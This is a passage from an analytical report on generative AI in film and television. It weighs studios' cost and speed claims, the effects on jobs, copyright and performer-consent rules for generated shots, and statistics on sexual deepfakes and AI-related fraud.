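AI probably doesn't explain most of that gap. In a newsletter, Chattaway quotes Erwin as saying that the first season cost less than one episode of some larger streaming shows. At that point AI had contributed to only 9% of the effects shots. Unless those shots would have been extraordinarily expensive without AI, the production was already cheap for other reasons, perhaps its cast or schedule. The $12 million to $15 million is also the price of a show on the scale of *Game of Thrones*, and it isn't clear that anyone would have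 paid that much for this one.

Reported time savings for a single episode depend on what is measured. Episode six of the first season of *House of David* tells the origin of the giant Goliath, and the crew filmed actors against green screens and generated the mountains, rain and winged angels around them. Runway, which supplied some of the tools, describes bringing scenes from the episode to life "in minutes". According to a marketing case study, *House of David Speeds Up VFX and Creates Photoreal Scenes*, the Goliath scene took a couple of weeks instead of four to five months, which would be roughly nine to eleven times faster. The minutes presumably refer to generating clips and the weeks to finishing the scene. The case study also gives the saving as "about five months", which is longer than the difference between its own figures.

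Erwin's next series, the three-part prequel *The Old Stories: Moses*, relied on the tools much more heavily. The Miami Herald reports that Ben Kingsley and a crew of 100 filmed it in one week on a Los Angeles soundstage, where a conventional production would have needed months and several locations. The crew built palace columns from cardboard boxes and used AI to cover them with carvings. Erwin generated the Red Sea in less than an hour, trying 18 versions of the parting, and Kingsley reacted to a wave on a surrounding LED screen. Erwin says the tools generally make production three to five times faster, for less than 30% of the cost.

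Erwin also used AI in *Moses* to make Kingsley look young, although Kingsley's performance itself was off limits to AI. CryptoRank's summary of Netflix's 2025 shareholder letter mentions the same use in *Happy Gilmore 2*. The gain is partly artistic, as it was with Tom Hanks and Robin Wright in *Here*, because one actor can play a character at every age. The saving is hard to estimate because the alternative might have been make-up, an older digital method or a second actor. If a second actor would have been hired, that actor loses the work.

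| Production | What the crew made | Claimed result | Baseline | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Eternaut* | One building collapse | Ten times faster | Traditional effects tools | Netflix's co-chief executive, in Engadget |
| *The Eternaut* | The same collapse | About a tenth of the cost | Eyeline's own estimate | Eyeline's head of studio, in TheWrap |
| *The American Experiment* | 17 minutes of enhanced footage | Half the time and half the cost | "Previous options" | Netflix's co-chief executive, in Netflix |
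| *House of David*, season 1 | Goliath's origin scene | A couple of weeks | Four to five months | A marketing case study |
| *House of David*, season 2 | Whole episodes | Under $5 million each | $12–15 million, as studios had assumed | A director of two episodes, in Miami Herald |
| *Moses* | Three episodes | Filmed in one week | Months on several locations | Press account of the production, in Miami Herald |

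None of these figures comes from an independent audit. A written bid from an effects house for the same shot, dated before the production chose to use AI, would be much better evidence. A studio could give one to a legislative committee in confidence.

### What one filmmaker can make

Independent filmmakers rarely have a quote for traditional production to compare with, because they couldn't have paid it. Kévin Mendiboure had the idea for the short film *Catacombs* about ten years before making it, and Dean says it was "unmakeable" until AI came along. It is easy to believe that a film like this would not otherwise exist.

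If each of Mendiboure's 3,229 generations lasted five seconds, they came to about 16,000 seconds of video. That would have cost roughly $200 at the lowest price in the Chinese comparison test from November, a little over one US cent a second. Better models cost more, so the real bill may well have been several times higher. But Mendiboure also spent 242 hours on the film, or six full working weeks, and at $25 an hour that time would be worth $6,050. The main cost of a film like this is now the income the filmmaker gives up while making it, rather than equipment or crew.

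Mendiboure made about 22 generations for each finished shot of *Catacombs* if the film has 150 shots, or about 11 if it has 300. Erwin's 18 versions of the Red Sea fall in the same range. Anyone who budgets for one prompt per shot is likely to underestimate by a factor of ten or more.

A smaller project, *Next Floor*, went at a similar pace. Its pseudonymous maker, van gogh pretzel 1998, reinterpreted a short film by Denis Villeneuve and Phoebe Greenberg without the original cast or location. It took about 120 hours over three weeks and almost 1,000 generated images and videos, or about eight an hour, compared with 13 an hour for *Catacombs*. The maker also performed the actors' expressions on camera and used the recordings to guide some of the generated faces. One person did the work of both a cast and a crew, but described the result as a demonstration of the technology's limits.

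Robert Gaudette is probably the best individual example of wider access. In *THE CLOWD MASTERS*, a podcast series about AI filmmakers, Doty traces his path from nonprofit worker to winner of Runway's 2026 festival. The winning film, *A Face Only A Mother Could Love*, lasts seven minutes and 50 seconds. According to Runway's *AIF 2026 Gallery* (2026), the top prize was $50,000 and a million credits for Runway's tools.

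Many more people are trying to make films with these tools. The festival had 300 submissions in 2023 and 6,000 in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Google's film award, which opened in September 2025, drew another 3,500, according to *'Lily', the winner of the Global AI Film Award* (Nakache, 2026). Some of these people would have made a film with a camera anyway, and some entered for the prize money. Still, the festival's twentyfold rise in two years is hard to explain unless the tools made it easier to produce something worth submitting.

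Being able to make a film is only part of access, and prizes provide little income. The ten film awards at Runway's 2026 festival total $79,500 in cash. If the festival drew as many films as in 2025, that is about $13 per film, and one film in 600 won an award. An entrant who worked as long as Mendiboure would earn an average of about five cents an hour. This means that cheap tools have not yet created many paid careers, though independent film has always paid badly, so the problem isn't specific to AI.

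The outlets also depend heavily on the companies that sell the tools. Runway requires every film at its festival to include generative video, and the 2026 jury included its own chief executive and executives from Adobe and Nvidia. The director Roger Avary and the Tribeca festival's co-founder Jane Rosenthal were also on the jury, and winning films are shown at partner festivals. But a festival that a vendor runs to promote its product is a weaker test of quality than one where the films compete with conventional work.

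Established filmmakers use the tools too. At the 2025 festival, the short-film curation site Short of the Week met Cutter Hodierne, who had won a Sundance jury prize for a short and was using AI to plan a feature with Runway as a partner. A director with a reputation, an agent and a relationship with a vendor may gain more from inexpensive shots than a beginner does. The tools widen access to production but may do little to widen access to money and audiences, where the larger inequalities are.

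### How audiences respond

There is little good evidence on whether viewers like generated footage. The first season of *House of David* had 44 million viewers, and the marketing case study lists the show's place at the top of Amazon's chart as one result of using Runway. But 91% of the season's effects shots used no AI, and people also watched for the story and the actors, so the show's popularity shows only that the AI shots didn't drive everyone away.

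*The Eternaut* came out in April 2025, and Sarandos discussed its building collapse in July, so viewers in the first three months had no announcement from Netflix to react to. TheWrap recalled that the news caused a stir in Hollywood. Engadget reported that the Oscar-nominated film *The Brutalist* also drew criticism for its use of AI tools. People were reacting to the involvement of AI, so their reactions are little evidence of whether the pictures looked wrong.

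Enthusiasm at festivals is just as hard to interpret. Runway's 2025 screening filled a large hall at Lincoln Center, but the audience had chosen to attend an AI film festival. A better test would be to show the same film to two groups, tell only one of them how the filmmakers made it, and compare how much each group liked it and how many people watched to the end. That would separate dislike of the pictures from dislike of the method, which matters for labelling rules because a label can only affect the latter.

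### The jobs behind the savings

Halving the cost of 17 minutes of footage means half as much money goes to the people who make such footage. On *Moses*, the palace set had room for only 20 extras, and AI supplied hundreds more. When the Miami Herald asked about the extras who had lost that work, Erwin said it was the wrong comparison, because the series would "have never been made otherwise".

That may well be true of *Moses*. Amazon approved it in January 2026 after Erwin showed a four-minute trailer made entirely with AI, and Kingsley was free only briefly. But Amazon would presumably have spent the money on something else, perhaps a series that hired more people. A crew of 100 working for a week provides 100 person-weeks of employment, while a conventional production employing as many people for three months would have provided 1,300. The effect on workers depends on what else the studio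 would have made, which is much harder to know than what Erwin would have made.

*AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026) finds that the US film and television industry lost more than 100,000 jobs in four years, nearly a third of its total. In the summer of 2026, employment was at its lowest since the 2008 recession. The Miami Herald reports a similar fall of 30% in entertainment jobs since a peak in 2022.

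Generative video can't have caused most of the early job losses, because the decline began before the first public video model came out. The 2023 strikes stopped much of Hollywood's production, and Politano points to mergers, work moving abroad and viewers leaving for social media. The later losses are harder to attribute to other causes. The creative industries were still losing about 50,000 jobs a year, and the losses had accelerated in the most recent months.

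Politano thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every digital branch of the arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment keeps growing. But the same pattern would appear if people watched more YouTube and less television, which would hurt digital media but not concerts. AI's effect is also hard to measure because companies keep quiet about using it, partly to avoid a backlash and partly to protect their copyrights. AI plausibly accounts for a minority of the jobs lost so far and a growing share of new losses, though the data don't support a specific percentage.

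American statistics also leave out many of the workers most at risk. Studios have long sent rotoscoping, which means tracing objects by hand frame by frame, to India and other countries with lower wages. If a Los Angeles production uses a segmentation model instead, the job disappears in Mumbai or Chennai and US employment does not change. The same production might even hire more people in California, as *House of David* may have done when it moved some filming there from Greece. Erwin presents the return of outsourced work as a benefit of AI, and it is for Los Angeles, but it takes work away from crews in Greece.

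Eyeline's chief executive, Jeff Shapiro, told TheWrap that the company was hiring in Korea and India, and it had opened a production hub in Hyderabad in March 2025. An effects house can add artists for complex shots while buying less routine tracing from subcontractors. A total headcount would not show that change, and the people who lose the routine work may not be those who get the new jobs.

There is more direct evidence of displacement in illustration, a neighbouring trade. Almost half of the UK illustrators surveyed by the Association of Illustrators had lost work to generative AI, according to Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026). They also reported tighter budgets and changed briefs. The figure counts illustrators who lost at least some work, not the share of work lost, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

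The result probably applies best to concept artists and storyboard artists, who also sell individual pictures that a client can now generate. It applies less well to compositors, who work in teams on shots that still need repair after being run through a model. A compositor may lose hours or a contract renewal without learning that AI was the reason, so a survey that asks about lost commissions could miss much of the effect.

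Effects executives are more reassuring, up to a point. At a conference in Turin in October 2026, Shawn Walsh of the effects company Cinesite warned against dumping an established process for one with an unknown outcome. Walsh expected the industry to need artists for the foreseeable future "to manage this transition to whatever we're transitioning to" (Lang, 2026, *Animation And VFX Leaders Discuss AI And Jobs At View Conference*). That reassurance covers work during the transition, but not after it.

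Another panellist, Laurens Ehrmann of the French effects company The Yard, stressed that artists' judgement is important as the tools speed up production. This is a problem for beginners because many artists develop that judgement through years of masking, clean-up and simple compositing, the tasks that models do best. A studio can save money by hiring fewer juniors for several years before it notices a shortage of experienced supervisors, and nobody includes the cost of that shortage in the price of a shot.

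### Whether savings pay for more production

The main reply to the objection about jobs is that if films cost less, studios will make more of them. Erwin has argued this since the first season of *House of David*. According to the reasoning Chattaway quotes, productions have become so expensive and slow that studios approve fewer of them, which leaves less work for everyone, so AI is "an antidote to job loss".

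Output has to rise a lot for jobs to stay level. If a production costs 30% of what it used to and spends the same share on wages, a studio must make 3.3 productions for each one it made before to keep total pay constant. At half the cost, it must make two. A studio that keeps its total budget fixed and spends all of it on similar productions will reach those numbers. Whether jobs stay level therefore depends on whether studios keep spending, and on what.

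Individual projects support Erwin's argument to some extent. When he first pitched *House of David*, studio executives told him to think of something smaller, but the series employed casts and crews for two seasons. *Moses* employed 100 people for a week on a Los Angeles stage. Lower costs plausibly helped both projects get approved.

According to UBC Allard, Erwin argued after the first season that AI would create jobs rather than remove them. By the summer of 2026, Hollywood employment had fallen to its lowest level in well over a decade. This doesn't refute his forecast, because employment might have fallen further without AI, and one director's productions are too small to affect the total. But anyone who cites the forecast as a reason to leave the tools unregulated should also say that the new jobs have not yet appeared in the employment figures.

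Netflix is the best place to look for reinvestment, because it has saved money with AI and publishes its accounts. On the July call, an analyst asked whether savings from AI would reduce the content budget or go into more content and better pay for talent. Sarandos answered that they would "likely be reinvested into more content". Netflix expected its content expense to rise by about 10% in 2026, compared with an average of 8% a year over the previous five years and 14% over the previous decade. The increase is consistent with reinvestment, but it is weak evidence, because content expense grew faster on average over the previous decade, for most of which Netflix had no generative video.

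Sarandos also said that Netflix keeps the growth of its content spending below that of its revenue. This partly supports the argument, because if revenue sets the budget, a cheaper battle scene doesn't shrink it, and the money stays available for other programmes. But those programmes may not employ the same people. Gerut attributes part of the 2026 increase to live events, which Netflix expected to take up 5% of its content spending. Money moved from an effects sequence to an American football game is still reinvested in content, but it doesn't provide work for compositors.

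Netflix also spends spare cash on buying back its own shares. It bought back a record $4.7 billion worth in the second quarter of 2026, helped by a $2.8 billion fee it received when its merger with Warner Bros. Discovery fell through. In October it announced that it would cut about 6% of its staff (nearly 1,000 jobs), and a week later it reported a 44% rise in quarterly profit, according to *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower* (Ortutay and Chapman, 2026). Netflix described the cuts as part of "organizational changes", and they should not be counted as jobs lost to generative video. They do show that a company can reduce its workforce while its profits and content spending are rising.

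Demand may eventually limit how many series studios make. Netflix reported that its members watched 2% more hours in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while it planned to spend 10% more on content. Better programmes can be worth more to subscribers without adding hours, as the company argues. But if viewing time grows this slowly, a studio that can make twice as many series for the same money will at some point do better by making fewer than that and keeping the savings.

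## Clearing a generated shot for release

A generated shot saves money only if the production can release it. Before release, someone has to check the tool, the copyright in the shot, the performers' consent and the distributor's rules.

Suppose a 62-year-old actor plays a character who also appears at age 30, in ten shots. The actor performs seven of those shots himself, and a model makes his face look younger. In the other three, the character sprints up a staircase, so a younger stand-in does the running and a model replaces the stand-in's face with the actor's face as it looked at 30. The actor belongs to SAG-AFTRA and signed his contract in California, and the film is for Netflix.

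### The tool and its training data

The vendor's terms determine whether the vendor may keep the footage a crew uploads and train future models on it. Netflix asks its production partners to use tools that do not store, reuse or train on production data, according to guidance quoted in TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*. A free consumer account may well not meet that standard. An editor who uses Seedance through Runway may have to read two companies' terms. Running an open-weight model on the production's own machines keeps the footage in-house, but then no vendor indemnifies the production if someone sues over the result.

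Copyright creates two separate risks. A finished shot may reproduce copyrighted material, such as a recognisable cartoon character in the background, and whoever releases the shot can be liable even if nobody meant to copy. The developer may also have copied films without permission to train the model. A claim over that copying would be against the developer. If it succeeded, the production might lose the tool, but the ruling would not by itself make every shot made with it unlawful.

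The biggest case over image and video models is still at the evidence stage. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, an American company that makes such models, in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed that September. The studios object to the training and to output that shows their characters. On 29 September 2026, a magistrate judge approved a procedure under which Midjourney must copy all the image and video training data for versions 4 to 8 of its model into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026).

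Midjourney is also seeking evidence about the studios' own use of AI. In June the court ordered the studios to produce some data on this but refused Midjourney's broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. *Midjourney wants the Hollywood studios that sued it to show the court* (Moon, 2026) reports that the company was again asking for such information in July. If the studios use models trained in the same way as Midjourney's, the company could argue that the industry treats such training as normal, though that would not make it legal.

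The two sides also disagree about a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' copying. Midjourney has cited it to try to narrow the case. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios reply that the ruling still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement. If developers are not liable for what their users make, rights holders will have more reason to sue the users, including film companies.

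In the US, whether training needs a licence depends largely on fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh factors including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for developers that had trained text models on books. But one held that building a library of pirated copies was not fair use, and the other thought that authors with better evidence of market harm could often win. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues in a brief against OpenAI that training serves no transformative purpose and that robust markets for training licences already exist. The brief is advocacy in a different case, but its point about markets may be stronger for film, because studios already license clips.

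The Motion Picture Association (MPA), the studios' trade group, sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter over Seedance in February 2026. On 17 August the two signed a pact covering Seedance and ByteDance's image model, Seedream, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) reports that ByteDance has added safeguards to the Seedance platform. Safeguards on output help the studios whose characters users were copying, but they don't resolve a production's concerns about the training data. ByteDance must still face a suit over claims that it scraped YouTube videos to train models such as its earlier MagicVideo, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026).

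Vendors that sell mainly to filmmakers have the same problem. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* reports that a car photography company has accused Runway and two other firms of using at least 100,000 of its pictures without permission.

Some developers therefore train on licensed material. Adobe promotes its Firefly video model as safe for commercial use, and Moonvalley sells filmmakers Marey, a video model trained on licensed footage. The main benefits are a lower risk of losing the tool to a court ruling and, on some plans, an indemnity, the vendor's promise to cover certain legal claims over the output. An indemnity usually has conditions, and a production should check whether it covers shots made from the crew's own reference pictures. It should also check the claim that the training material was licensed, because Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about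 5% of the images used to train Adobe's first Firefly image model were AI-generated, some of them with Midjourney.

The reference pictures are the harder problem for the de-aged actor. The best record of his face at 30 is probably a film he made in the 1990s, which belongs to another studio, so his own consent doesn't clear those frames. Netflix tells partners not to train or fine-tune models on performers' or rights holders' material without legal clearance, so the production needs a licence from the old studio or pictures from somewhere else. Family snapshots may also need permission, because copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it.

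### Who owns the shot

In January 2025, the US Copyright Office set out its test for AI-assisted work in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. Copyright covers the expression that a human author contributed, and the Office judges that contribution case by case. A person's own drawing or footage counts if it is still perceptible in the output. Creative changes to the output also count, as does creatively selecting and arranging several outputs. A prompt alone does not count with current tools, because the user states an idea and the model determines how to express it.

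The U.S. Copyright Office does not treat repeated prompting as authorship. It compares the practice to rolling the dice again, and in 2023 it refused to register a picture whose maker reported revising the prompt at least 624 times. So Kévin Mendiboure's thousands of generations for *Catacombs* would not by themselves make him the author of any one shot. His editing, sound and arrangement of the shots would probably give him copyright in the film as a whole, but someone could still copy a single generated shot, perhaps without infringing anything.

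The copyright position is different when a shot starts as a filmed plate, because the crew chose the framing, light and performance, and these remain visible after a model removes a van or alters a face. According to the Office's report, a film with AI-generated effects or backgrounds can have copyright as a whole even if the effects on their own do not. All ten de-aged shots started as filmed plates, so anyone who copied them would also copy protected material. The generated skin texture might have no protection on its own, but few people would want to copy it separately.

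Suppose the same film opens with a five-second view of the town in the 1990s, made entirely from a prompt. A rival could probably reuse that view. This hardly matters for a street scene, but it would matter a great deal for a monster that the studio hopes to sell as a toy. A production therefore has good reason to have an artist draw the monster first and use the drawing as an input. The Office also accepts detailed work on the output as a basis for registration. In January 2025 it registered an image built by inpainting one region after another, citing the maker's selection and arrangement.

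The Copyright Office's test for human authorship is its own reading of the law, and courts can disagree. A federal appeals court held in March 2025 that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted, but the applicant had named a machine as the sole author, so the judges didn't have to decide how much human work is enough. When a production registers a film, it has to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial. It should therefore keep the plates, drawings and successive versions that show what people did.

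### What the actor agrees to

SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA*, the union's agreement with the major studios, treats changes to a recorded performance differently from a new performance by a replica. The production needs the performer's consent to alter a performance digitally, unless the performance remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". Changes for cosmetics, wardrobe, continuity or adding visual effects don't need consent. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* explains that these exceptions let producers "fix it in post".

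The seven shots that the actor performs himself probably fall within the exceptions, because the script makes the character 30, he speaks the scripted lines, and the model changes only his apparent age. If the director later has the model turn his frown into a smile, the shot is no longer as performed, and the production needs his consent. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), "scripted" now means a script that the performer received no later than the last day of performing the scene. A producer therefore can't write new dialogue afterwards and call the altered shot "scripted".

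The three staircase shots look more like the use of a replica, because they create the impression that he ran up the stairs. The contract requires clear consent to such footage, with a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use and the performer's separate signature or initials. Whether that requirement applies here is arguable, because the contract exempts any situation where it already permits a double, and a footnote excludes activities that no human could perform without serious risk to life or health. Asking for his consent is much easier than arguing about those exceptions after the shoot.

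Pay depends on how many days of work the replica replaces:

replica pay = estimated production days × the higher of the performer's daily rate and the union minimum

If filming the staircase shots would have taken the actor one day and he earns $6,000 a day, the production owes him $6,000, plus residuals (payments for later showings) if the shots stay in the film. It owes nothing extra if his existing fee would have covered that day, or if he also performed in the same scene in person. The contract gives the example of an actor who is filmed in the front seat of a car and then shown in the back seat using a replica. So if the actor is filmed in person speaking to someone at the foot of the stairs in the same scene, the production may not owe the $6,000.

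The 2026 agreement runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030 and changes several of these terms. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin to members, shows how the union interpreted some of the earlier terms.

| Situation | 2023 agreement | 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from the film's own footage, without a scan | Coverage open to argument | Same protection as a scanned replica |
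| Replica made outside the production, for instance by the performer | Consent, with pay left to negotiation | Consent, at least the day-performer rate, and residuals |
| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting from 1 July 2027 |
| Use during a strike | Permitted within the limits of earlier consent | Barred where the use needs consent and the performer could refuse to work |
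| Storage | No terms | Access only for people with a business need, and reasonable security |

The row on scans matters for the ten shots because a model can learn a face from ordinary footage. Under the row on dubbing, if the film starts shooting in spring 2027, Netflix does not have to ask the actor before releasing it with his replica speaking Spanish.

California's AB 2602 and similar laws in New York and Illinois extend the idea of a specific description beyond union contracts. They make a replica clause unenforceable if it allows a replica to do work the person would otherwise have done in person, it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and the person had neither a lawyer negotiating the deal nor a union agreement covering replicas. A clause allowing "any digital use of the performer's likeness" would fail if a non-union actor signed it without a lawyer. A safer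 clause would name the three staircase shots, state that the face will look about 30, and rule out new dialogue.

These laws add very little for the union actor, because his union's agreement already covers replicas. They also don't apply to the seven shots he performs himself. They mainly help people with no agent or union, although a vague clause can survive if the performer's lawyer negotiated the licence.

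Requiring consent also gives actors limited protection. SAG-AFTRA tells members that a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a replica. Since 2026 the producer has needed an "articulable business reason" to ask for a scan, but doesn't have to volunteer the reason. A star can bargain over this, but a day player will often have to sign or lose the job. If the production breaks the replica terms, the 2023 agreement sends the actor's claim to arbitration and limits the remedy to money, so the actor can't use the claim to stop the film's release.

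SAG-AFTRA members approved the 2026 agreement with 91.42% of the vote (SAG-AFTRA, *Summer 2026*, 2026). But only about 19% of those eligible voted (Dalton, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026), so roughly one eligible member in six voted for it.

### Synthetic performers and Tilly Norwood

The production could avoid needing the actor's consent by generating a young man who resembles nobody. The dispute over that option became serious when Eline Van der Velden, founder of Particle6, said that talent agents were interested in Tilly Norwood, the company's computer-generated performer. SAG-AFTRA replied that Norwood was not an actor but a computer-generated character, made with a program trained on performers' work without permission or pay. Van der Velden called Norwood a creative work and denied that it was meant to replace a human being.

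The union objects to both training and lost jobs, and its contracts deal with them separately. Under the 2026 terms, a studio that sells an unaffiliated company a licence to train a public, commercial model on union performances must notify the union and, if asked, discuss the deal. Performers get no veto or guaranteed payment. The clause doesn't mention models that a studio trains for its own use, and it can't bind a developer that scraped the films.

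The 2023 agreement required notice to the union and a chance to bargain whenever a synthetic performer took a human role. Many people expected the union to demand in 2026 that studios also pay into a fund the amount a member would have earned. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, the studios rejected this "Tilly Tax" outright because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Producers agreed instead that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film compared with both a human actor and a digital replica of a real performer, who has consent and pay rights.

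Nobody has defined "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that the uncertainty will deter producers, because an arbitrator can award more than a human performer would have earned. Crabtree-Ireland also expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month. That would be a serious delay for a production like *Moses*, which filmed in a week. But the deterrent depends on how the first arbitrators interpret the phrase, and a producer who stands to save enough money may risk arbitration.

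The de-aged role is an easy case. A replica of the actor would look like his younger self, so the production would struggle to explain what an invented face adds.

### Netflix and the Academy

Netflix asks its partners to report any intended use of generative AI. Low-risk uses that meet five principles are unlikely to need legal review, but a finished shot fails one of them, which requires the generated material to be temporary and not part of what the production delivers. Netflix also requires written approval whenever the output includes a performer's likeness, so the ten shots need approval on two grounds.

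Some of Netflix's rules on performers are stricter than the SAG-AFTRA contract. Netflix wants explicit, documented consent for any digital replica of real talent, and urges caution over even subtle edits that change a performance's emotional tone. The seven shots that probably need no consent under that contract may therefore need it in practice. A sensible producer would describe all ten shots in one signed rider.

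Netflix's guidance also covers people who never worked on the film. Netflix warns partners against asking a model for a character with "Meryl Streep's nose", and against creating a fake news segment in which a real journalist delivers an invented statement, even as background. The company is asking for restraint in fiction, where lawmakers have the most trouble with free speech. It can set such a rule more easily than they can because a filmmaker who dislikes it can take the project elsewhere.

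Mark Lezama, a copyright litigator, points out in Knobbe Martens' *Mark Lezama Discusses Netflix's AI Content Policy with World Trademark Review* that Netflix's guidance ultimately depends on its partners' compliance. A small effects house three contracts away from Netflix might use an unapproved tool to meet a deadline, and Netflix might not be able to tell from the finished shot.

Awards rules matter to fewer films but follow a similar pattern. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) limits the acting awards to credited roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" and requires human-authored screenplays. The Academy can also request more information about a film's use of AI. NPR's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026) called this a blow for Norwood, whose Instagram account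 had looked forward to the Oscars in March. But Binns and Thomas (2026) stress that the rules do not ban AI and leave voters to judge whether humans substantially drove a film's creative direction. They trace the change partly to disputes over altered voices in *The Brutalist* and *Emilia Pérez*.

The de-aged actor should remain eligible, since he consented and performed most of the role. To show that he "demonstrably" performed it, the production should keep his seven original takes. The takes would also help if the effects team enters the film for a visual effects award, because voters for that award must watch reels comparing shots before and after the effects.

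### Whether private rules are enough

Studios can make a decent case that these checks leave little for a statute to add. By the time the ten shots reach an audience, the production has cleared the source pictures, obtained written consent, paid for the replaced day of work and satisfied a distributor that can refuse delivery. The people who wrote these rules know how films get made, so they exempted cosmetic fixes and continuity repairs that a legislature might have covered by accident. They can also revise the rules fairly quickly. The Academy reviews its rules every year. The MPA got its pact with ByteDance six months after the cease-and-desist letter, while the Midjourney suit was still at the evidence stage after 15 months.

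However, the private rules may not be this strong without law behind them. ByteDance had a reason to negotiate because the studios could sue for copyright infringement. SAG-AFTRA, which negotiated the most detailed of the private rules, evidently doesn't think they are enough. It tells members in its bulletin that right of publicity laws would help against misuse by third parties, and that it is seeking further legislation.

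The bigger weakness is limited coverage. The SAG-AFTRA agreement binds only the producers that sign it, and Netflix's guidance binds only companies that want to work for Netflix. A non-union actor in a low-budget film may be protected by neither and may sign whatever contract the producer provides. The three state laws are useful because of this gap, and they show that a legislature can adopt a contract term that studios already accept. A solo filmmaker such as Mendiboure is bound mainly by the vendor's terms and general law, and may not know which questions to ask.

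None of the four checks stops someone who never planned a proper release. Ruairi Robinson needed no rider or distributor to generate a video of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt on a rooftop, and someone making a sexual video of a colleague won't seek either. The tool's safeguards might stop them, but an open-weight model can run without any. A new statute should avoid making productions that already pass all four checks get the same consent twice in different words. When a video hasn't gone through those checks, the person shown in it needs a right that doesn't depend on a contract, and laws against unauthorised replicas are meant to provide one.

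## Weighing the creative gains against misuse

Legislators who want to protect people from unauthorised fakes have to decide how much interference with lawful filmmaking to accept. Campaigners on both sides tend to cite large totals, such as millions of sexual images or the value of the whole film industry. The misuse totals deserve scrutiny because people often quote them without knowing how they were counted.

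### Sexual deepfakes

For years the standard statistic was that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic. It dates from 2019, when the Amsterdam company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online. A 2023 count put the share at 98% and found that 99% of the people shown were women, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024). The 96% figure is now mainly of historical interest. In those years, making a deepfake usually meant swapping a face, but a current total would have to include joke fights between film stars, fake advertisements and much else that nobody has listed. The share also doesn't measure scale. If pornographic deepfakes doubled while harmless ones quadrupled, the percentage would fall even though the harm had doubled.

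The best recent counts cover still images. On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini, made by Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI. Users of his social network X then flooded Grok's public account with requests to undress women and children in real photographs. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

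One estimate put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated about 3 million sexualised images of men, women or children over 11 days. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for the research group AI Forensics, covers a slightly earlier period.

| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Share |
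|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 posted on 1–7 January | Sexual images of women, found by two AI models with some manual checks | At least 41% |
| CCDH, in Conger and colleagues | A random 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in suggestive fluid | 65% |
| Bouchaud | About 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |

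Another researcher, Genevieve Oh, found 85%, according to TechSpot. Differences in definitions and dates matter more to this spread than sampling error, which is only about one percentage point for a random sample of 20,000. None of these shares measures consent. CCDH didn't examine the original photos or prompts, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes, so Musk's own bikini picture would fit its definition.

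The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images in CCDH's sample. These scale up to about 23,000 images, but chance alone could put the true figure between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

Even the lowest estimate is very large by earlier standards. MrDeepFakes, once one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. A video is not equivalent to a still, and many of the Grok images showed swimwear rather than nudity, but those differences are far too small to account for the jump in volume.

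Percentage increases can also mislead when the starting number is tiny. Euronews (2026) reports a 26,385% rise in AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery since 2024. An increase from 13 items to 3,443 would produce that figure, and it closely matches the counts of AI abuse videos that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, has published for 2024 and 2025. Thousands of such videos in a year are alarming, but the percentage mostly reflects how few the charity found in 2024.

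### Fraud and political deception

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has the most detailed American count of AI-related fraud. People filed 22,364 AI-related complaints with the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI, so the total includes scams in which a chatbot wrote love letters and, presumably, those in which a fake firm promised to trade shares using AI. Investment scams account for $632 million of the losses, and the FBI does not separate the ones that used a fake video from the rest.

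The true losses could also be higher, because a victim who never realised a video was fake would not mention AI. The FBI began using this label in 2025, so its figures don't yet show a trend.

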